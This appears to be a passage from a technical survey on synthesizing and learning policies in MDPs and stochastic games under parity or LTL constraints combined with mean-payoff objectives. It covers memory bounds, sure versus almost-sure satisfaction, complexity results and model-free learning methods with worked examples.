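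Without a parity condition, two rewards ranked by priority can be combined into one. If both players use memoryless strategies, the run ends in a cycle of at most n steps. Over such cycles, two different averages of the first reward, r₁, differ by at least 1/n², and two averages of the second, r₂, differ by at most 2W. The combined reward M · r₁ + r₂ therefore ranks the cycles correctly if M > 2n²W. For a game with ten states and rewards between −1 and 1, any M above 200 is enough. M depends only on the size of the game and its rewards, whereas the weight λ on satisfaction probability in an MDP depended on transition probabilities that the designer might not know.

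### An opponent and chance together

In a stochastic game, the agent chooses the move in some states, the opponent chooses in others, and chance determines the rest. Dantam and Mayr determine how much memory the agent needs in such a game to satisfy a parity condition and have a strictly positive mean payoff with probability one. In an MDP, a memoryless randomized policy is enough. With an opponent, the agent may need as many memory modes as there are different even priorities, but never more.

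| Strategy | Memory modes in MDPs, worst case | Memory modes in stochastic games, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| deterministic | exponential | at most doubly exponential |
| randomized | 1 | number of different even priorities |

Their lower bound uses games with no random states. In the smallest one, the opponent chooses "low" or "high", then the agent chooses "low" or "high", and the two repeat this forever. Each choice leads to its own state, and the only move from there is to the other player's decision state. Dantam and Mayr require the largest recurring priority to be even, so the priorities below are 4 minus theirs.

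| Choice | Reward | Priority of the state it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| opponent, low | −1 | 2 |
| opponent, high | −3 | 0 |
| agent, low | 2 | 3 |
| agent, high | 4 | 1 |

The two decision states have priority 3, and the moves back to them earn nothing. There are two even priorities, 0 and 2.

The agent wins if it copies the opponent's last choice. Each round then earns either −1 + 2 = 1 or −3 + 4 = 1 over four steps, so the mean payoff is 1/4. If the opponent chooses "high" infinitely often, priority 0 recurs. If the opponent eventually chooses only "low", so does the agent, and the smallest recurring priority is 2. Both priorities are even, so the task succeeds.

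The agent has to remember the choice to copy it, because it reaches the same decision state after "low" and "high". Without memory, it can only choose "high" with some fixed probability p.

- If p > 0, the opponent always chooses "low". Priority 1 then recurs with probability one and priority 0 never occurs, so the task fails.
- If p = 0, the opponent always chooses "high". Each round earns −3 + 2 = −1, so the mean payoff is −1/4.

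Every memoryless strategy therefore succeeds with probability 0 against some opponent, although one bit of memory guarantees success. If the opponent chose "high" with a known fixed probability, the game would become an MDP and the agent would need no memory. The agent could always choose "high" if that probability was positive and always choose "low" if it was zero.

The larger games in this family give each player n choices and have n even priorities. Dantam and Mayr prove that any strategy with fewer than n modes has no guaranteed chance of success, even if it randomizes and the opponent can't observe its memory.

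Their proof that this number of modes is always enough follows the recursion on priorities. If the smallest priority is even, the agent alternates between two phases. In the first, it mostly follows a memoryless strategy for the mean payoff, but in states where it has a chance of reaching the smallest priority, it heads there with a small probability at each step. It also ends the phase with a small probability at each step. If that probability is 0.001, the phase lasts 1,000 steps on average, although the agent doesn't count them. In the second phase, it uses its strategy for the smaller game until the run leaves that game. The agent may need to act differently in the same state depending on the phase, so it needs one extra mode to track which phase it is in. If the smallest priority is odd, it doesn't need an extra mode.

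Randomization saves much less memory when several average rewards must all be positive at once. Dantam and Mayr describe a game in which the opponent makes k binary choices and the agent must then copy all of them, because any mismatch that keeps occurring makes at least one average negative. The agent needs 2ᵏ modes to remember the choices, even if it can randomize. With k = 20, the game has 120 states and 40 average rewards, but the agent needs more than a million modes.

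## What does it cost to satisfy the specification on every run?

An opponent threatens the task and the reward alike. A designer may want the agent to prepare for the worst only where the task is concerned, and to judge the reward by the known probabilities. The objective is then to

maximize G(σ) among the policies σ under which every possible run satisfies φ.

This is sure satisfaction, which, unlike P(σ) = 1, rules out even failing runs whose total probability is zero.

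In the example model, a policy can satisfy the task on every run and still reach the lexicographic optimum. The earlier policy, which takes "safe" and then stays in w n times in round n, reaches this optimum, and its only possible run satisfies the task. An agent that instead leaves w with probability p at each step has a possible run on which it never leaves, so it satisfies GF c almost surely but not surely.

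The two requirements coincide in every model for safety tasks, as they do for the energy condition, because every failure can be seen in a finite history that has positive probability. They differ only for tasks like GF c, where no finite history shows that the run has failed.

### A loop that the agent may have to leave

Suppose an agent repeats a trial that succeeds with probability 1/2. The states "hit" and "miss" record the result of the last trial, and the agent starts in "hit". From either state, it can try again and earn 1, or move permanently to a third state, "out", where it earns 0 per step. The task is to visit "hit" or "out" infinitely often, so these states have priority 0 and "miss" has priority 1.

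An agent that never leaves has a mean payoff of 1. It also gets infinitely many hits with probability 1, because the chance of k misses in a row, 2⁻ᵏ, tends to 0. But every finite sequence of misses has positive probability, so a run with no hits is possible, and that run fails the task.

To satisfy the task surely, the agent can set itself deadlines. In round n = 1, 2, 3, …, it tries until it gets a hit and then starts the next round. If it has missed m + n times in a row, it leaves. No round can last forever, so every run either reaches "out" or contains infinitely many hits. The agent leaves in round n with probability at most 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺ⁿ⁾, so the probability that it ever leaves is at most

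2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺²⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺³⁾ + … = 2⁻ᵐ.

Its mean payoff is 1 if it never leaves and 0 if it does, so the expected mean payoff is at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ. For m = 10, this is more than 0.999.

No policy that surely satisfies the task earns 1. If every trial misses, the agent must leave after some finite number k of trials, because otherwise an endless run of misses would be possible. The first k trials all miss with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the expected mean payoff is at most 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Unbounded memory is always enough to reach the optimum under almost-sure satisfaction, but under sure satisfaction there may be no optimal policy, only a limit that policies can approach.

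Finite memory does much worse. As in {w, c}, an agent with only N memory modes would eventually repeat itself: after N + 1 misses in a row, it would have been in "miss" twice with the same mode, so it could go on missing forever. To satisfy the task surely, it must therefore leave after at most N consecutive misses. In any block of N trials, all of them miss with probability 2⁻ᴺ. The chance that the agent is still trying after k blocks is at most

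(1 − 2⁻ᴺ)ᵏ,

which tends to 0 as k grows. With probability one the agent eventually leaves, and its mean payoff is 0. Randomizing doesn't help, because the argument depends only on which runs are possible.

The drop from almost 1 to 0 can take a long time to show. An agent that leaves after 40 misses in a row makes 2⁴¹ − 2 trials on average before leaving. At one trial per second, that is about 70,000 years, none of which affects the mean payoff.

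### Computing the limit value

Almagor, Kupferman and Velner (2016), in *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis*, solve the general problem for finite MDPs with a parity condition. They minimize a cost and require the largest recurring priority to be even, so the account below reverses both. Their algorithm computes the limit value, which is the supremum of G over all policies that surely satisfy the task:

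1. Treat chance as an opponent, solve the resulting parity game, and remove every state from which the agent can't be sure of success, together with every action that might lead to such a state.
2. Find the maximal accepting end components of what is left, and compute the best mean payoff in each while ignoring the priorities.
3. Give every state in an accepting component that mean payoff as its reward, give all other states a reward below any in the model, and solve the resulting MDP for average reward alone.

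No policy can beat this value, since a run that satisfies the task settles in an accepting component with probability one. To show that policies can come arbitrarily close to it, Almagor and colleagues add deadlines to the earlier combination of a payoff policy and a visiting policy. In iteration i, the agent follows the payoff policy for 2^(2ⁱ) steps and then spends γ · n · 2ⁱ steps trying to reach the smallest priority, where n is the number of states and γ is a constant. If it hasn't visited the smallest priority by the end of the iteration, it switches permanently to a policy that wins the parity game. Step 1 ensures that such a policy exists.

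Every run then satisfies the task, either because the agent gives up and plays to win, or because it visits an even smallest priority in every iteration. Let λ < 1 be the highest probability, over all starting states in the component, that the visiting policy needs more than n steps. The agent never gives up with probability at least

∏ (1 − λ^(γ·2ⁱ)), for i = 1, 2, 3, …,

and a large enough γ brings this product as close to 1 as the designer likes. As before, the visiting phases become a negligible share of all steps. In iteration 5, the agent spends more than four billion steps on the payoff policy and only 32γn on the visit.

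Steps 2 and 3 would be the same if the task only had to succeed with probability one, so sure satisfaction lowers the limit value only through the states and actions that step 1 removes. In the trial example, step 1 removes nothing because the agent can leave from "hit" and "miss", though it almost never does, and the limit value is 1. Without the action "leave", step 1 would remove both states, and no policy would surely satisfy the task.

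The loss in reward can be as large as the rewards allow. Suppose the agent could instead choose a second loop, which has the same odds and a reward of 5 per trial but no exit. It would choose that loop under the lexicographic rule and earn 5. Sure satisfaction rules out entering the loop, so the agent's limit value stays at 1.

Sure satisfaction also makes the computation harder. Almagor and colleagues prove that computing the limit value is in NP ∩ coNP and at least as hard as solving parity games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. Only step 1 is hard, since the other steps take polynomial time. If the task only has to succeed with probability one, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time.

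### When finite memory is good enough

Almagor and colleagues show that finite-memory policies can't always approximate the limit value. In their example, policies with unbounded memory bring the cost per step arbitrarily close to 1, while every finite-memory policy that surely satisfies the task costs 10. They therefore give a second algorithm for the best value that finite-memory policies can approach. This algorithm also puts the problem in NP ∩ coNP.

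This algorithm uses only accepting components called super-good. In such a component, some finite-memory policy reaches, with probability one and without leaving the component, an even priority smaller than every odd priority there. Any run under this policy that never reaches such a priority still satisfies the parity condition. The agent can alternate between following the payoff policy for k steps and following this one, and its mean payoff approaches the best in the component as k grows. Conversely, a finite-memory policy that surely satisfies the task settles in super-good components with probability one.

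The loop of "hit" and "miss" is accepting but not super-good, because an agent that stays in it may miss forever. If we replace "leave" with an action "force", which earns 0 but always leads to "hit", the component becomes super-good. An agent that forces a hit after ten misses in a row makes 2,046 trials on average between forced hits, so its mean payoff is 2,046/2,047, or about 0.9995. Finite memory failed in the original version because leaving was irreversible. An agent with any fixed deadline would eventually reach it, leave, and lose all future reward.

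As one application, Almagor and colleagues study a controller that must meet its specification for every input but should read its sensors as rarely as possible, on average over random inputs. In their example, the controller has one input a and one output b. As long as b has held at every step so far, the specification only requires a to hold infinitely often, so the controller need not read a at all. If the controller ever switches b off, it must copy a to b from then on, which requires reading a at every step.

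A finite-memory controller must switch b off after a long enough absence of a. Random inputs produce such an absence with probability one, so the controller's long-run sensing cost is 1 reading per step. With unbounded memory, the controller can read a for up to iM steps in round i. If a never holds during those steps, it switches b off. Otherwise, it stops reading for a number of steps that grows exponentially with i. The chance that it ever switches b off is at most 1/(2ᴹ − 1), slightly more than the 2⁻ᴹ given in the paper, so the expected cost tends to 0 as M grows. For LTL specifications, computing the lowest sensing cost takes doubly exponential time, no more than constructing a correct controller while ignoring cost.

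### A second task instead of a reward

*Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* replaces the reward with a second parity condition, which must hold with probability at least c, or strictly more than c. The first condition must still hold on every run. Deciding whether a policy exists that meets both requirements is again in NP ∩ coNP and at least as hard as solving parity games.

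The two versions of the trial example show why the exact threshold matters. In the version with "leave", suppose the second task is never to leave. The agent can achieve it with any probability below 1 by setting m high enough, but not with probability 1. In the version with "force", suppose the second task is to force a hit only finitely often. If the agent forces a hit after n misses in round n, the probabilities of forcing have a finite sum, so it satisfies the second task almost surely and the first surely. With finite memory, it would force a hit infinitely often with probability 1, so it would satisfy the second task with probability 0.

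The algorithm therefore looks for two kinds of end components. In both, the agent can satisfy the two conditions together with probability one. For a threshold of more than c, the agent may leave the component when it has to rescue the first task, as in the version with "leave". If c is the highest probability that policies can approach and the agent has to attain it exactly, the agent must be able to rescue the first task without leaving the component.

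If the second objective is only to reach a target, finite memory is enough. For any c below the highest probability of reaching the target, the agent can try to reach it for a fixed number of steps, enough to succeed with probability above c, and then switch to a policy that surely satisfies the task. The switch is safe because the target only has to be reached once.

An opponent makes the combination harder. *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games* (2018) shows that deciding whether the agent can ensure one parity condition surely and another almost surely is coNP-complete in stochastic games, whether or not the agent is limited to finite memory. For MDPs, the problem remains in NP ∩ coNP if the agent may use only finite memory. *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) finds that finite memory is enough in stochastic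 games if the second condition is a Büchi condition. The number of memory modes is at most proportional to the number of states times the largest priority in the sure condition. The second task in the "force" version isn't a Büchi condition, because it requires something to stop happening.

### Several targets at once

*Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives* (Berthon, Katoen and Winkler, 2024) extends the problem to several targets, each with its own required probability. The targets must be sinks (states the agent never leaves), but one sink may count for several targets.

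The example is a game show where a contestant can win a bike, a surfboard or both. The contestant chooses one of two pairs of dice and rolls either die of that pair. A red die lands on "repeat" half the time.

| Die | Repeat | Both prizes | Bike only | Board only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, pair 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| green, pair 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| red, pair 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| green, pair 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

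The show must end on every run, so the contestant can't keep rolling a red die indefinitely. Without this rule, rolling the red die of pair 1 until it gives a prize wins the bike with probability 1 and the board with probability 1/3. With the rule, the contestant must eventually switch to the green die. After k rolls of the red die, the probability of winning the bike is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so it can come as close to 1 as the contestant likes but never reach it.

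If the contestant ranks the prizes lexicographically with the bike first, no best strategy exists. If the board comes first, the only way to win it with probability 1 and surely end the show is to roll the green die of pair 1 immediately, which gives no chance of the bike. Ten rolls of the red die of pair 2, followed if necessary by the green one, would win the board with probability 0.9997 and the bike with probability 0.334. Strict priority combined with sure satisfaction therefore gives up a 0.334 chance of the bike to raise the probability of winning the board by 0.0003.

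Once the algorithm has removed the states from which sure success is impossible, the parity condition doesn't affect which strict thresholds the agent can meet. It can affect only points exactly on the Pareto front. Berthon and colleagues' algorithm for non-strict thresholds therefore computes the front exactly, which takes exponential time because the front can have more than polynomially many corners.

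| Second objective, with sure parity | Complexity | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| highest expected mean payoff, as a limit | NP ∩ coNP | infinite |
| another parity condition, with a required probability | NP ∩ coNP | infinite |
| one target, with a required probability | NP ∩ coNP | finite |
| several sinks, each with probability more than its threshold | NP ∩ coNP | finite |
| several sinks, in lexicographic order | NP ∩ coNP | finite |
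| several sinks, each with probability at least its threshold | exponential time | finite |

### Is it worth guarding against runs of probability zero?

If the model's probabilities are exact, the extra protection has no practical value. In the trial example, the agent that never leaves succeeds with probability one and earns 1. The agent with deadlines earns slightly less and avoids only a set of runs with total probability zero.

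The main reason to require sure satisfaction is that the probabilities may be wrong. Berthon and colleagues point out that a sure objective doesn't depend on their exact values. If a fault makes every trial miss from some moment on, the agent that never leaves fails the task forever, whereas the agent with deadlines eventually notices the lack of hits and leaves.

But with a deadline of m + n misses, it may take a long time to notice. After a million trials, the agent is in about round 500,000, so it would wait for half a million misses in a row. Deadlines can grow much more slowly. If the agent leaves after m + 2 log₂ n misses in round n, rounded up, the probability that it ever leaves a working loop is at most

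2⁻ᵐ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 1.65 · 2⁻ᵐ.

For m = 20, the deadline in round 500,000 is 58 misses. The finite-memory agent reacts sooner because its deadline is fixed at 40 misses. It is the better choice for a machine that will run for decades rather than forever, even though its mean payoff in the model is 0.

Sure satisfaction protects the task from errors in the probabilities, but not the reward. If the deadlines are based on an overestimate of the success rate, a run of bad luck can make the agent leave when it should stay. For example, if trials actually succeeded one time in ten, the agent with deadlines of 20 + n misses would have about a 68% chance of leaving at some point, although it could earn 1 per step forever by staying. The agent with a fixed deadline of 40 misses would leave after about 670 trials on average.

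The guarantee also depends on which transitions the model includes, so a fault that the designer left out can still make the agent fail. But if the designer adds every conceivable fault, there may be no policy that satisfies the specification on every run. No policy does so in the earlier variant of the example model where "go" fails one time in ten, because "go" could fail every time after "safe", and "risky" may lead to d. Sure satisfaction is most useful when the agent has a fallback that doesn't depend on chance, such as an emergency stop, and when the designer requires sure satisfaction only for the part of the specification that the fallback protects.

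## Can such policies be learned in an unknown environment?

Every method so far requires the designer to know which transitions are possible, and most also require their probabilities. An agent in an unknown environment has to learn these by trying actions and recording what happens. A single unseen transition can change the satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.

Suppose that in the example model "return" leads from c to w with probability 1 − ε and otherwise to d. If ε = 0, the agent can still satisfy GF c with probability one after "safe". For any positive ε, it fails with probability one, because it has to make infinitely many trips to c and one of them will end in d. Under the lexicographic rule, it should then take "risky". But if ε is one in a million, the agent has a 99.9% chance of making 1,000 trips without reaching d, and so without discovering that ε is positive.

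A known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities solves this problem. If the bound is 0.01, the agent misses a possible transition in n samples with probability at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. After 299 samples that all return to w, the agent can therefore rule out the transition to d at 95% confidence. An action could have up to 100 successors with this probability, and 757 samples are enough to see all of them with 95% confidence. The required number of samples grows only logarithmically with the size of the model, so for 1,000 state-action pairs, 1,444 samples of each are enough for the same confidence.

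Without such a bound, no number of samples is enough to rule out unseen transitions, because a transition with probability 1/(20n) stays unseen in n samples with probability at least 0.95. An agent that keeps sampling every action will eventually see every possible transition, but it can never determine that it has. Voloshin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that some LTL tasks are not learnable in the "probably approximately correct" sense, which requires a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a limited number of samples. The lower bound makes such learning possible, but the designer has to supply it, and no amount of data can confirm it.

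### Known transitions, unknown probabilities

*Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible and a lower bound πₘᵢₙ on their probabilities. The agent has to learn the probabilities and the rewards during a single endless run. Before it starts, it can use the earlier graph algorithm to remove every action that might lower the satisfaction probability below one. For a safety task, it could then run any ordinary learning algorithm on the remaining actions. For a task like GF c, removing actions is not enough, just as in a known model.

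In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between actions a and b. Two unknown probabilities, x and y, determine which action earns more: b is better if x > y, and otherwise a is at least as good. The task requires the agent to visit a certain state infinitely often, which it can't do by always playing b. The agent

1. tries each action n times and estimates x and y;
2. plays a forever if the estimate of x is not the larger one;
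3. otherwise plays b for K steps, then a once, and repeats this forever.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray from its mean. It implies that 877 trials of each action are enough to estimate both probabilities to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. When K is large, the cost of playing a is small, just as it was in {w, c} when the number of stays in w was large.

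If the agent is unlucky and its estimates rank the two actions wrongly, it earns less than it could. It still satisfies the task with probability one, because it plays action a infinitely often whichever action it ranks higher.

The general algorithm works the same way in any accepting end component. The agent explores at random, builds an estimated model and computes a policy with the best mean payoff in that model. It then alternates forever between a long phase of this policy and a short phase of random actions, which visits the smallest priority often enough. The algorithm needs only finite memory and satisfies the parity condition with probability one. For any positive ε and γ the designer chooses, its mean payoff is within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − γ. If the smallest priority of the component is odd, the agent first uses its estimates to pick an accepting component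 inside it.

With unbounded memory, the agent can keep learning forever. Its exploration periods grow longer, but the periods between them grow so much faster that the fraction of steps spent exploring tends to zero. In an accepting component, the agent then satisfies the task and achieves the exact optimal mean payoff, both with probability one, so not knowing the model doesn't reduce its long-run average. If the task must hold on every run, the agent also needs a fallback for when the smallest priority has not occurred for too long, and it is guaranteed to reach the optimum only with probability at least 1 − γ.

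The amount of data needed for these guarantees can be enormous. Long-run averages depend on the ratios of small probabilities. If an agent moves from A to B with probability 0.01 per step and back with the same probability, it spends half its time in A. If the probability of leaving A is really 0.02, it spends only a third of its time there. Křetínský and colleagues therefore require an error of at most

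ε · πₘᵢₙ / (24n)

in each estimated probability, where n is now the number of states and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.1, πₘᵢₙ = 0.01 and ten states, this is about 0.000004. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 100 billion samples to estimate a single probability that precisely with 95% confidence. The bound on the exploration time also grows exponentially with the number of states, because an agent that moves at random may take that long to reach some of them. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how much less data would be enough in practice.

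### When the agent has to stop comparing

Křetínský and colleagues argue that no algorithm can give stronger guarantees. The clearest case resembles the earlier machine model, in which the machine may visit repair only finitely often and has to pass through it to change modes. Suppose the earnings in the slow and fast modes depend on unknown probabilities. The machine can compare the modes only a finite number of times before it settles in one of them. There is always some chance that its estimates are misleading by then and it stays in the worse mode forever. So even with unlimited memory, no policy can bring the mean payoff within a small ε of the optimum with probability one. Switching modes until the data show for certain which is better doesn't work either, because if both were equally good, the machine would keep switching forever and fail the task.

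Finite memory is less of a limitation when the agent can always return and try again. An agent with finite memory can't reliably find the exact optimum, since it can't distinguish two actions whose probabilities are almost equal. Křetínský and colleagues also state that it can't get within ε of the optimum with probability one, but their proof sketch considers only an agent that learns once. An agent could instead discard its estimates after each cycle and learn again. Suppose each new set of estimates has a 5% chance of favouring the worse action, which earns 0.2 less per step. Over an endless run, these mistakes reduce the average reward by 0.01 per step with probability one, and the repeated exploration reduces it slightly further. The agent therefore risks a permanent loss only where it eventually has to make a choice it can't reverse.

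In a model with several maximal end components, the guarantee covers only the component where the run ends up, not the choice of which component to enter. Křetínský and colleagues leave that choice open and compare it to the Canadian traveller problem, in which a traveller finds out whether a road is blocked only on reaching it. They also assume that the task can succeed with probability one. In the example model, their agent would never take "risky", and the method would not apply if "safe" did not exist.

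### Learning from a simulator

Voloshin and colleagues don't assume that the possible transitions are known, but they give the agent a simulator. For any state and action, the simulator draws a next state from the true distribution, as often as the agent asks. The agent can therefore test "risky" thousands of times without ending up in d. The method also requires a lower bound πₘᵢₙ on the nonzero probabilities and a positive cost for every step. It has four steps:

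1. Sample every action in every state often enough to discover all possible transitions, and compute the accepting maximal end components.
2. For each component, find a policy with nearly the lowest average cost. The planner considers all transition probabilities that are consistent with the samples and uses the most favourable ones. It keeps sampling until the remaining uncertainty is small. As before, the final policy includes a small probability of random actions, so that accepting states recur.
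3. Plan a route from the initial state to these components, as described earlier.
4. Follow the route until it reaches a component, then switch to the policy for that component.

In step 3, the planner replaces strict priority with a penalty for failing to reach an accepting component. The objective is J + λg, the cost of getting started plus λ times the average cost afterwards. The penalty is V̄/ε_φ, where V̄ is an upper bound on this objective and ε_φ is the loss of satisfaction probability that the designer will accept. A route whose probability of success is more than ε_φ below the optimum then incurs an additional expected penalty of more than V̄, which outweighs any reduction in J + λg.

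A designer who knows πₘᵢₙ can calculate a sufficient value of V̄ even without knowing the model:

V̄ = cₘₐₓ · ((1/πₘᵢₙⁿ − 1)/(1 − πₘᵢₙ) + λ),

where n is the number of states in the product and cₘₐₓ is the highest cost of a step. The fraction is the expected time until n consecutive successes if each has probability πₘᵢₙ, which is the longest an agent could take to get started. With ten states and πₘᵢₙ = 0.1, this is about 11 billion steps. In their experiments, Voloshin and colleagues set V̄ to values between 10 and 150.

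Their main theorem bounds the number of samples needed for each pair of a state and an action. Up to logarithmic factors, it is

1/πₘᵢₙ + (1/ε_V²) · ( n²V̄⁴/(cₘᵢₙ²ε_φ⁴) + λ² Σ nᵢ²cₘₐₓ²/(1 − Δᵢ)² ),

where cₘᵢₙ is the lowest cost of a step, the sum runs over the accepting components and nᵢ is the number of states in component i. Δᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 if the agent's position in the component depends on where it started for a long time. With probability at least 1 − δ, the computed policy then has a satisfaction probability within ε_φ of the optimum, and its value, J + λg multiplied by the satisfaction probability, is within ε_V of the optimal value.

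The three terms correspond to finding the possible transitions, planning the route and estimating the average costs. The route-planning term is usually the largest. Halving ε_φ multiplies it by 16, and with the value of V̄ calculated above, V̄⁴ alone exceeds 10⁴⁰.

The version in the paper's appendix allows paths through one accepting component to a lower-cost one by planning a separate route for every nonempty set of target components. With ten components, it solves 1,023 problems instead of one, but the bound on the number of samples remains polynomial in the same quantities.

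### The simulator method in practice

In their 2022 experiments, Voloshin and colleagues needed far fewer samples than the theorem requires. One test uses a version of Pacman on a 5-by-8 grid. The agent must eventually collect food and always avoid a ghost, which chases it with probability 0.4 at each step and otherwise moves at random. The theory requires about 350 samples per state-action pair just to find the accepting components, but the planner found a good policy after 11 samples per pair, or about 66,000 in total.

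The comparison method, Logically Constrained RL (LCRL), uses Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from experience without building a model. In Pacman, the new planner's probability of success rose much faster than LCRL's, even when LCRL received a lower cost for making progress in the automaton. Voloshin and colleagues warn that this extra incentive removes any guarantee, because an agent can collect it by repeatedly following an automaton cycle that contains no accepting state.

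They also tested a discretized version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. LCRL failed to learn the task on its own, but did relatively well when they lowered the cost of accelerating in the direction of travel. The new planner succeeded without this change.

These experiments provide little evidence about average cost. Every step cost 1, so all policies had the same average cost, and the agent could only improve its satisfaction probability and the time it took to get started. The Pacman runs also ended after 100 steps and counted as successes if the agent had found the food and avoided the ghost. An agent with a one-in-10,000 chance of meeting the ghost at each step would survive 100 steps with probability 0.99, but it would eventually meet the ghost with probability one.

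### Learning in a single run without resets

Kazemi and colleagues' agent learns during one uninterrupted run, without a simulator, a known list of transitions, or resets to its initial state. Their method mainly requires that the agent can reach every state from every other, so that it can recover from any mistake. The component {w, c} meets this requirement on its own, but the full example model doesn't, because an agent that tried "risky" once would spend the rest of its run in r or d.

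The task must also be an absolute liveness property, which means that adding any finite history before a run that satisfies it gives another run that satisfies it. GF c, FG c and F a meet this condition, but G ¬a does not, because the added history could contain a. The designer can turn any satisfiable formula φ into an absolute liveness property by writing F φ, but this can weaken the task considerably. For example, "never a" becomes "a only finitely often", so the agent may violate the original rule any finite number of times while it learns.

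Even then, the product can contain dead ends that the process doesn't have. For example, a limit-deterministic automaton for FG a ∨ FG ¬a can't go back after its jump. An agent that jumps to the wrong part of the product can still move anywhere in the process but can no longer reach the other part.

Kazemi and colleagues add an action that restarts the automaton, which makes the product connected. From any pair (x, q), the agent can go to the initial state of the process, restart the automaton there and then reach any other pair. Finitely many restarts do not violate the task, because it allows any finite history. The penalty for each restart, described earlier, makes a policy that restarts at a steady rate worse than one that eventually stops restarting.

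The penalty doesn't prevent an agent with unbounded memory from failing the task. For the task FG a, such an agent could leave the states labelled a less and less often, restarting the automaton each time. The penalties would then average to zero in the long run, and the agent would appear optimal despite failing. The guarantee therefore covers only deterministic memoryless policies on the product, which are the ones the learning algorithm looks for.

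### Average reward instead of discounting

Most reinforcement learning uses discounted rewards, where a reward received after n steps is multiplied by γⁿ. Here γ is a discount factor below 1, no longer a probability of error. Discounting keeps the total finite and makes learning algorithms easier to analyse, but it favours rewards that come soon.

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step where it is and could earn 2 per step at another site, after a journey of n steps without reward. To maximize average reward, it should always go. To maximize discounted reward with discount factor γ, it should go only if γⁿ > 1/2, which requires γ > 0.9931 for a journey of 100 steps and γ > 0.9993 for one of 1,000. A designer who doesn't know the environment can't tell how close to 1 γ must be. Kazemi and colleagues also point out that learning becomes slower and less stable as γ approaches 1.

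They use Differential Q-learning instead, an algorithm for average reward. It keeps an estimate r̄ of the best average reward and a table Q(x, a), which compares the actions by how much better or worse than average the agent does after taking them. When action a leads from x to y, the algorithm computes the error

e = reward − r̄ + max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a), with the maximum over the actions b in y,

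and then adds αe to Q(x, a) and ηαe to r̄. The step sizes α and η are small positive numbers. Suppose the agent in {w, c} learns only from the external reward, all its estimates are 0, and α = η = 0.1. The first time it stays in w, the error is 1, so Q(w, stay) rises to 0.1 and r̄ to 0.01. Once r̄ has reached 1, staying no longer produces an error.

The estimate r̄ converges to the best average reward if the model is connected, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the agent keeps trying every action in every state at comparable rates. This guarantee needs no lower bound on the transition probabilities, but it holds only in the limit, so the agent can't use it to decide when to stop learning.

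Kazemi and colleagues compared their average-reward method with two discounted methods, one from *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* and one from Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2020). In the first experiment, no method could reset the agent. For each method and each of ten models, they drew 200 random combinations of parameters and trained with each for 10 million steps. On many models, neither discounted method produced a policy with a positive satisfaction probability under any combination. The average-reward method succeeded with at least one combination on every model, though many other combinations failed.

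The experiment doesn't show how much of this advantage comes from averaging, because the average-reward method also had the restart action, which the discounted methods lacked. Without that action, an agent can get stuck in one part of the product whatever kind of reward it receives.

In the second experiment, the discounted methods could return the agent to a good initial state at regular intervals, and the experimenters tuned all parameters by hand. All three methods then learned optimal policies. The table gives training times in seconds for five of the ten models.

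| Model | Product states | Average reward, no resets | *Omega-Regular Objectives*, with resets | Bozkurt and colleagues, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Across ten models, the average-reward method was the fastest on three and the slowest on three, including the two largest. Discounting can therefore work well when resets are available. When they aren't, for example because nobody can carry a robot back to its starting point, the average-reward method still offers a way to learn.

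### Adding a second reward

To combine the task with an external average reward, Kazemi and colleagues stack two copies of the product. In the upper layer, the agent collects the external reward, and at each step it drops to the lower layer with probability β. In the lower layer, they subtract a constant from every reward, large enough that the best step there earns less than the worst step in the upper layer. The agent returns to the upper layer when it takes an accepting transition. It can also return without one, but it then receives a large penalty.

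For {w, c} with β = 0.05 and a constant of −1.1, the best policy is to stay in w while in the upper layer, which lasts 20 steps on average. When the agent drops, it goes to c and back, which takes two steps and returns it to the upper layer. The external average reward is 20/22, or about 0.909. With the constant included, the agent's own average is (20 − 2.2)/22, or about 0.809. If the agent received a penalty of p each time instead of making the trip, it would average (20 − p)/21, so the trip is better when p is above about 3.01.

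The external average in {w, c} is 1/(1 + 2β), or 0.99 for β = 0.005. The penalty needed in this model never exceeds 3.2, which is far below the general bound in the proof when β is small.

By the main theorem, this works in every connected model with an absolute liveness task. For every ε > 0, there is a threshold for β, and for every β below it, a threshold for the penalty. If each parameter meets its threshold, every deterministic memoryless policy that maximizes the average reward in the two-layer model has the highest possible satisfaction probability and an external average reward within ε of the lexicographic optimum. This holds because the model has only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. The detours to accepting transitions lower the average by an amount roughly proportional to β, so for small enough β they can't make a policy with a lower external reward look better.

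After training, the agent can reach the exact optimum by shrinking β as it runs, though it then needs unbounded memory. Kazemi and colleagues state this for every sequence of β values that tends to 0, but the sequence must also have an infinite sum, as 1/i does. If β were 1/i² at step i, the agent in {w, c} would, with probability one, eventually stay in w forever and fail the task.

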